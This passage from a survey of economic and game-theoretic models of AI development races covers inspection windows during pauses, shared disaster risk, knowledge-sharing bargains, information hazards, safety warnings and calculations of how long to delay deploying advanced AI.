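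The time available for catching a cheater can also shrink during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop advancing AI while their stock of computer chips continues to grow. At the start, the laggard is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Half of that time is needed because the laggard has less to copy as it closes the gap. With more chips, it would need only 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the violation would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

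Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught leads to a race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

But as the time available shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the chance that high. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, the agreement is no longer worthwhile after about 19 months. Gan has no evidence for the underlying national payoffs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the 19-month figure. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both sides racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

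### When the cost of disaster cancels out

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger makes restraint easier, at least when stopping or pacing removes the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) studies the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Tan concludes, by contrast, that a disaster that harms both rivals equally has no effect on when they deploy, no matter how bad it would be.

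Two states are competing to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and the state wins a prize worth *V*, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than *I*.

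For example, suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each state $100 billion, and the prize is worth $30 billion. Deploying first has an expected value of −$6 billion and coming second has an expected value of −$20 billion, so a state would deploy even though it expected a loss. It would deploy for any prize above $12.5 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above $37.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If a disaster cost each state $1 trillion instead, the lower limit would stay at $12.5 billion and the upper limit would rise to $262.5 billion.

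An actor that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If a state thought its own AGI had an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's had a 70% chance, deploying first would seem to reduce the expected cost of disaster by $10 billion. That would cover the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy however small the prize. A worse potential disaster would increase this incentive.

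Tan lets the value of the prize fluctuate at random, as economists often do when modeling the timing of an investment. But the fluctuations do not affect these thresholds, which come from comparing payoffs at a single moment.

That comparison is also the source of the conflict with Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's equations, someone deploys at that moment whatever the state decides, and the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys. Tan calls the rival's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The probability of safety rises with research time, but neither state can gain by waiting, because Tan calculates the payoff from coming second on the assumption that the other has already deployed.

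The disaster is shared in Fudenberg and Koh's models too, so sharing alone doesn't stop its harm from affecting the decision to race. That depends on whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* reproduces Tan's result in the special case where a rival never notices a firm's restraint. The firm then does better to race at any level of danger.

A small change to Tan's payoffs shows how much depends on this. Let there be a probability *c* that if one state holds back, the other does too, and neither deploys until the danger has passed. To be cautious, give that outcome a value of zero. Holding back is then at least as good as deploying if

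c ≥ (πV − I)/[(1 − π)D].

If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 70% likely to follow. If it would cost $1 trillion, 7% is enough. The cost of disaster cancels out only if *c* is exactly zero. Otherwise, a worse disaster favors restraint. The same logic applies in Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence, where waiting preserves the peace and has a value of zero. The more destructive a war would be, the larger the prize must be to justify a first strike.

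In Stafford and colleagues' game, a worse disaster lowers enmity, which makes it easier for tied actors to wait.

The difference affects whether a limited accident might slow the race. Tan argues that a severe but survivable AI disaster would do so only if it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to share the prize or make deployers post a large deposit. If the loser were guaranteed a quarter of the prize in the example above, the threshold for deployment would double to $25 billion, and an equal split would remove the reason to be first. Those measures would work even against a rival that never held back. But if each side thought the other might respond to restraint, an accident could also slow them down just by convincing both that a disaster would be worse than they had thought.

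A race can leave its participants worse off in expectation even without cancellation. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, the expected value is positive. As Fudenberg and Koh note, firms in that model decide once and for all, so a firm that holds back cannot influence its rivals.

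Tan's assumption may be better for a rival that has already committed to deployment or whose conduct nobody can observe. It fits less well when the leading developers can watch each other and still have several decisions to make. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but they describe rivals whose choices depend on each other, a situation Tan's equations leave out.

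## Models in which rivals share or reveal what they know

In the models so far, a discovery benefits only the side that made it unless a rival copies it, and no one deliberately shares knowledge. But a leader can choose to give knowledge away, and either side can choose to reveal or hide its progress. Sharing knowledge can give a laggard a reason to stop racing. The effects of revealing progress are harder to predict, because the news can either reassure a rival or alarm it.

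### Trading older discoveries for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model two states that research "basic" AI, which is useful in itself. Any discovery at the frontier might also be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation and ends the race. One state starts at least one discovery ahead. Each period has four steps.

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
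2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of a discovery and a separate fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. Both learn whether either has reached transformative AI.
4. If neither has, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Nobody knows how many discoveries transformative AI will take. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the last, so a state that has made twenty has no reason to think it is closer than when it started.

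A state that is ahead gets the full benefit of what only it knows, but the two states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, so sharing a discovery halves its value to the leader.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently. This threat depends on past conduct, so it is not possible under the Markov strategies used in most race models.

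The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing the research. Accidents are half as frequent, because only the leader is trying anything new and Stafford and Trager assume that knowledge the leader has already tested is safe to pass on. The leader still has accidents. The model leaves out the risk that transformative AI itself goes wrong, so the bargain reduces risk only before the breakthrough.

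### How large the gap has to be

In one example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. A tenth of frontier discoveries bring transformative AI, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if they share it. Each state that does research imposes an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period on both states. The winner of the race gains 1 per period afterward and the loser loses 4. Both states discount the future by 5% per period.

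Stafford and Trager find that the laggard breaks the bargain when it is one discovery behind, both states keep it when the gap is two, and the leader breaks it when the gap is three or more. The amounts below follow from their rules and numbers.

| Gap | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | +3.3 | Race |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | Bargain |
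| 3 | +5.8 | −0.5 | Race |
| 4 | +7.8 | −1.3 | Race |

The leader is most tempted to cheat just after a discovery, when the bargain requires it to share an older one with the laggard. Keeping the older discovery to itself is worth 0.45 per period, or 9 in total. The leader loses 6.7 from the race that follows, however far ahead it is, because the laggard causes accidents and learns slightly more than it would have under the bargain. The danger of being overtaken adds about 5.5 to this loss at a gap of one, 3.1 at a gap of two and 1.7 at a gap of three. The leader stops sharing at a gap of three because the total loss is then less than the gain of 9.

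Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It requires high stakes, though one might expect a bigger prize to make cooperation harder. If losing the race carried a penalty of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it could never lose more than about 7.8 by racing.

When basic discoveries are worth less, a large gap prevents a race. With the other numbers unchanged, if a discovery is worth less than about 0.33 per period, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. Between 0.33 and 0.50, it would keep doing research for the basic discoveries, but the leader is willing to share at any distance just to prevent the laggard's accidents. Above 0.50, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather race. If basic discoveries are valuable enough, the two can't reach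 a bargain at any gap.

In the example, the bargain works at only one size of gap. That makes it hard to use, because nobody can count the discoveries that separate two countries' AI programs. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure the gap, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

### Why sharing can be more credible than payment

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. A single payment fails unless someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail. The leader keeps learning while the laggard does not, so the gap grows until the laggard would no longer bother to race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before the gap gets that large, and a leader that expects that response will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning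 applies at every smaller gap, so the two never make a deal.

When the leader shares knowledge, the gap stays constant and the laggard can always resume the race with the same chance of winning. Sharing has the greatest advantage over payment when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off. When discoveries are rare, payments can work because the leader takes so long to get out of reach. Stafford and Trager find that in some cases only payment works. They also mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works. That wouldn't improve the laggard's ability to race, so it would probably become less effective over time, as payments do.

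The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and only an accident will expose it. It may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or damaging. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader has to share on a fixed schedule. With a 40% chance of a discovery each period and a transfer every three periods, the leader would discover nothing to replace what it gave away in about 22% of the intervals between transfers. After enough of these intervals, the gap would close and leave the leader with nothing to share. The bargain would then end because the laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating. Stafford and Trager did not analyze both kinds of secrecy together.

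Leaks are a further problem, because a leader that cannot prevent them has less to offer in a bargain and less to withhold if the laggard cheats. Gan assumes in one calibration that a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's ideas. Rivals could still exchange commitments. In Gan's example, if both countries make a verified promise to do matching amounts of safety research, the time they can sustain a pause rises from about 19 months to 25.5.

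### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager named their solution after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states might increase greatly within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons.

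By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers and getting nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised their draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article IV commits the treaty's members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

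Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Some states were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers wanted a deal, while most were far enough away to find help with nuclear energy attractive. Not all historians agree that the treaty exchanged civilian help for giving up nuclear weapons. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it shared nuclear technology with some states that never joined. Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever the United States intended, the promise of civilian help was essential to getting other states to sign.

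A more serious objection is that civilian help can spread weapons technology. Studies by Kroenig (2009), Fuhrmann (2009), and Brown and Kaplow (2014) provide evidence that states receiving technical help with civilian nuclear programs are more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons program, and Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. These results are compatible, since help might make a bomb easier to build while the fear of losing that help makes building one less attractive. It is hard to separate cause from selection in either case, because a government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and one that does not want a bomb gives up little by signing the treaty.

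The model cannot settle this objection because it assumes that transformative AI always requires discoveries the leader has not yet made. Under that assumption, old discoveries can never complete the laggard's project. The nuclear powers, by contrast, already had the bomb, so each transfer of civilian technology could bring another state closer to building one. The treaty is therefore better evidence that states will accept such a bargain than that the knowledge they receive is harmless.

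### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A state that shares its discoveries also reveals something about how advanced it is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that this information can be harmful even when it doesn't help anyone build the technology.

Each team in the race has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than any speed a team can gain by reducing safety.

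Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can beat it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where *e* is enmity. The laggard does not try to win as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is 80% for a lead of 0.2 and 30% for a lead of 0.7. If the teams are level, both choose zero safety.

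Armstrong and colleagues compare this race with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which teams don't know even their own. Their formulas give the following risks for two teams.

| Enmity | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
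| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows nothing about its position has an even chance of being ahead, so it has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones can be careful. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams' capabilities are close, even if both are strong, and this becomes rare more slowly. Public information is therefore usually the most dangerous when capability matters a lot. The first row is an exception, with fairly low enmity and capability mattering little.

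### When the better performer might lose

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces this result to the extreme assumptions that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The paper relaxes both, as does its later version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu and colleagues).

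In the later version, if a state's performance score is higher than its rival's by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 73% if it is 10. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, *m* is in effect infinite, so the leader always wins.

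A state gains less by cutting corners when the race is less decisive, so risk is usually lower. This reduction is largest when capabilities are public, because states that know they are nearly level cut the most corners in a decisive race. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and riskier above that. Even if the race is completely decisive, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% here with either public or private information. Openness therefore adds little risk in this example, although it doubles the risk in the last row of the table above.

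Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race, but the example mostly concerns how many missiles each side built rather than how safely it built them. In October 1957, by contrast, public news of the Sputnik launch led the United States to speed up its own delayed satellite project.

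The other change lets the loser's safety matter too. This makes every state less careful, because safety slows it down as much as before but brings it only part of the benefit. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's mattered, unless that level was already at its maximum.

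### Why close races are dangerous in some models but not others

For two states that are level and know it, the effect of decisiveness is easy to calculate. Each has a 50% chance of winning. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times enmity. But if the state was going to win anyway, which happens half the time, the cut costs it ε. The two effects balance when

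(m/4) × s × enmity = 1/2, which gives s = 2/(m × enmity).

If the result is above 1, both states choose full safety. With enmity at 0.9, they do so whenever *m* is below about 2.2. The other rows of this table come from solving the same model for states that are not level.

| Difference in capability | Risk at m = 2 | Risk at m = 5 | Risk if the best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% |
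| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Close races are by far the most dangerous in the two more decisive cases. At *m* = 2, however, a tie carries no risk, and a gap carries a small risk because the laggard cuts corners while the leader does not. This laggard is a mild version of the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' knowledge-limit game.

The laggard does more damage in that game for two reasons. It can cause a disaster before anyone has won, whereas in the one-shot models its carelessness either matters only if it wins or counts for at most half of overall safety. Unlike level rivals, it also has no well-understood version to fall back on. In the one-shot models, every state can trade any amount of safety for speed, so two level rivals can keep undercutting each other in small steps.

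The one-shot models probably fit better when developers are deciding how many weeks of testing to skip and a small lead is enough to win. The knowledge-limit game fits better when safety depends on experience that the laggard lacks. Which model fits better could change as a race nears its end.

Models of a one-shot race also leave out the main benefit of information in a longer one. Stafford and Trager point out that rivals who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's conduct, so knowing about that conduct can support an agreement. In a one-shot race, a state can use the same knowledge only to decide how much risk to take.

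### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer may also reveal its progress without meaning to. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

In Ding's main example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the competitor gains by speeding up after a warning if it thinks the laboratory that issued it is at least 60% likely to be advanced. But advanced laboratories have more to lose from being chased, so they are more likely to keep quiet. If the competitor always sped up after a warning, only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings.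 Advanced laboratories then report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

Warnings still reduce the overall probability of an accident in this example, but only by 0.02 percentage points. Larger rewards for reporting would produce more warnings but also more racing, and could make accidents more likely. Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk when a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would also harm it. This is because the laboratory would stay silent if it expected its competitor's response to do more harm than the warning prevented.

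Accident risk falls much more, by 0.16 percentage points, if laboratories can also report privately to defenders and a private report prevents two-thirds as many accidents as a public one. In that case, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, and the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

These results assume that the competitor can still catch up. Ding notes that news of a lead it could not overcome would discourage it instead. The results also assume that the competitor has not promised to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that slow down together, each firm needs to know about the other's progress before deployment, so a channel that kept this news from competitors would make their agreement harder to sustain.

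## Calculations of how long to wait

The race models so far mostly use illustrative numbers. Some recent papers estimate how long developers should wait before deploying very capable AI, or how much more slowly they should build it. The estimates range from no delay to decades, and nobody has measured the inputs that matter most.

### Deaths during the delay against the risk of catastrophe

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a single decision-maker, with no rivals, who chooses when humanity deploys superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Deployment might kill everyone. If it goes well, it produces medicine that can restore the old to youthful health. The decision-maker wants to give people alive today as many more years of life as possible, on average.

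Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, deploying now is better than never deploying as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. But a 97% risk would be a poor choice if waiting could reduce it, so the main model asks how long to wait.

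Let m₀ be the death rate before deployment (1/40 a year) and m₁ the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400 a year). Safety research reduces *p* at a continuous rate *r*. Waiting for a short time *dt* lowers the risk by rp·dt, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1/m₁ years of life. People also gain *dt* of ordinary life. But each person has a probability m₀·dt of dying in the meantime, and so of missing (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

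rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁, which simplifies to p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at p₀, above this threshold, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

| Yearly fall in risk | Deploy when the risk reaches | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
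| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The thresholds are high because people die during the wait. When the risk is 19% and falling by 10% a year, waiting another year would reduce it by slightly less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die. For a given starting risk, the delay is often longest when safety improves at a middling pace, because fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to deploy, and slow progress lowers it too little to justify waiting.

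The 40-year figure comes from population statistics, but the 1,400-year figure is a judgment about future medicine. Raising it would barely change the results, but if success gave people only 60 years, the threshold in the middle row would fall from 19% to 6%, and the delay with a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to almost 11 years. Bostrom tries a wide range of values for the starting risk and the pace of safety research.

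The answer also depends on how people value a very long life. Each row of this table adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | Risk of 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| People discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
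| Life after deployment is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years add less to a life that is already long | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

### Hurrying to a capability and then pausing

Bostrom distinguishes the time it takes to reach AGI from a pause between reaching it and fully deploying it. Safety work should progress fastest early in the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work.

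In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and halves the risk, from about 30% to 15%. The same 1.3 years before AGI existed would reduce the risk by only about an eighth.

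Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this scenario, if the decision-maker can also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best time to deploy is 4.1 years from now instead of 6.3, but the risk at that point is about 20% instead of 15%. The benefit of hurrying is that fewer people die before deployment.

A fixed pause can't be adjusted to what developers learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Suppose AGI already exists, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

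Tests can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one scenario the best fixed pause is 6.3 years, but a decision-maker who responds to tests waits 4.2 years on average, with waits ranging from 1.6 years for the safest systems to 6.1 years for the most dangerous. In another scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduce the risk at deployment from 15.1% to 11.5%.

Bostrom warns that a real pause could backfire. It might come too early and use up political support, or push development into secret programs and less cooperative countries. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively afterward. Bostrom thinks these problems are least likely if a developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so this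 kind of pause would be short.

### Whose lives count and how fast safety improves

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than their preferences. Many people care about future generations, and Haggstrom doubts that they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

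In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not consider the paper's standpoint correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom anticipates this defense and rejects it because he fears that policymakers will use the calculation as a guide.

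Even a modest concern for future generations lowers the risk at which immediate deployment is best. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, humanity would survive the wait, and a delay would do future people no harm. If their existence mattered as much in total as the long lives of everyone alive today, immediate deployment would be best only when the risk was below 10%, instead of 19%. If it mattered ten times as much, the limit would be 2%.

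Bostrom also cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs the risk from AI only against other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats posed a risk of 0.1% a year, an AI risk that started at 20% and fell by 10% a year would justify a delay of 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

The calculation can also go wrong if safety research is slower than expected. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the decision-maker expects it to halve every year. The best plan is then to deploy after 3.9 years, at an expected risk of 3.4%. If the risk falls by only 10% a year and nobody notices, the risk on that date will be 33%.

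Gan stresses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but that does not give a regulator a number to use.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Bostrom's formula, a technology becomes safer as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In Stafford and colleagues' game, too, nobody learns anything from using the technology. But some dangers appear only when many people use a technology.

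*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn whether a technology is safe. In *learning by waiting*, evidence arrives over time while the scale of the technology stays the same. In *learning by use*, which the paper calls learning by doing, evidence comes from scaling the technology up. Scaling can mean development as well as deployment, so the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects once AGI exists partly depends on learning by use.

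Waiting delays the benefits of a good technology. Use is risky because the model assumes that nobody can reverse an increase in scale.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. A technology has an 80% chance of being good, in which case full use is worth 10 a year to society. Otherwise, society loses 30 a year from full use. The table gives society's expected gain over two years, assuming that it moves to full use in the second year unless bad news has arrived.

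| What reveals the truth during the first year | Full use at once | Use at a tenth of full scale first | No use in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The passage of time | 4.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Use, even on a small scale | 4.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

A ban for the first year is best if waiting is enough to learn how harmful the technology is, while a small trial is best if learning this requires using it. A firm that bears only a third of the harm would go straight to full use in every case, because it expects to gain 12 from full use and at most 8.4 from any other choice.

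Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a regulator should limit how far the technology can scale up by each date and adjust this limit as evidence arrives, a policy they call an *adaptive speed limit*. In the case where only use reveals the truth, the regulator would allow a tenth of full scale in the first year, then lift the limit after good news or freeze the scale after bad news. A permanent cap at a tenth would give society only 0.4.

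The best limit at each date is the scale the regulator would choose, given the information it has, if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm knows nothing more, no policy can do better. If the firm does know more, it may decide to stay below the limit. The model assumes the firm is at least as keen to scale up as society is, so society also benefits when the firm prefers to hold back. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself, without having to know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Among the policies with the best guarantee of this kind, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

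The result does not determine a safe pace, because the regulator still has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful, how bad the harm would be and what future evidence might show. A year's trial would also reveal little about side effects that take ten years to appear. The model includes only one firm, so it does not cover a rival that the regulator cannot control.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that if a company buying AI expects faster progress, waiting or running a small pilot can become more attractive than deploying fully now. This is most likely when a system installed today would gain little from later improvements, and when the pilot teaches skills that the company can reuse.

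### What a month of delay is worth in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan adds competition. Three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, a stretch Gan calls the takeoff period. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

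| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | The group's estimate for a different safety policy, which Gan applies to a pause |
| Computing power for capability and safety research | 50% and 5% | Assumed |
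| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Part of the danger that comes from having a capable system rather than from advancing to a stronger one | Half | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
| Effect of a year of safety research | Cuts the remaining danger by 64% | Fitted to the 40% |
| Advantage of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing laboratories choose the 50% share |

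The 75% and the 18 months are therefore inputs to the scenario, not findings. The model calculates how much a common rule would slow the laboratories down and how strong the contest must be to explain the assumed speed.

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. The *value of a month* is how much *H* falls if the laboratories slow down enough to arrive a month later. At racing speed this value is 0.083, so one month would reduce the probability from 75% to about 73%. The extra month's safety knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.108, but spending longer with dangerous systems raises it by about 0.026.

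For the three laboratories together, a month of delay costs only 0.0025 in discounting, so a common rule should slow them until the value of a month falls to that level. A single laboratory that speeds up also improves its odds of winning, which is worth another 0.025 a month. Its own research adds only a third of the industry's danger. It therefore stops speeding up when

(value of a month)/3 = 0.0025 + 0.025, which gives a value of about 0.083.

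| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule applies to all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Only two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

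The common rule almost stops capability research, but AI still advances because computing power keeps growing. The probability under the rule is about 4% only if the inputs are changed, for example to a full-speed takeoff of 36 months, a 25% share of computing power for safety, or a full-speed probability of 25%.

The rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and ignores customers and people who die during the delay. But counting deaths at Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year would not change the conclusion. A person alive at the start has about a 24% chance of living to see a successful outcome if the laboratories race, and an 82% chance under the common rule. If the full-speed probability is 25%, the chances are about 72% and 87%.

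How the laboratories use the extra time may matter as much as its length. In the third row, they keep only 5% of their computing power on safety. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also allows a delay of at most 12 months, but one laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then repeats the full-speed path with the larger supply of computing power and uses the surplus for more safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, even though the calculation assumes less productive safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

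Racing laboratories offset part of any safety gain by speeding up, as in Stafford and colleagues' game. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the laboratories sped up. If only one laboratory adopted the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. If all three published every capability finding immediately and in full, they would slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories delay publication and keep some research private.

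### Where the calibration fails

For some inputs, no advantage from being first can make the laboratories choose the 50% share that Gan assumes. The calibration fails when

- the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months
- the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%
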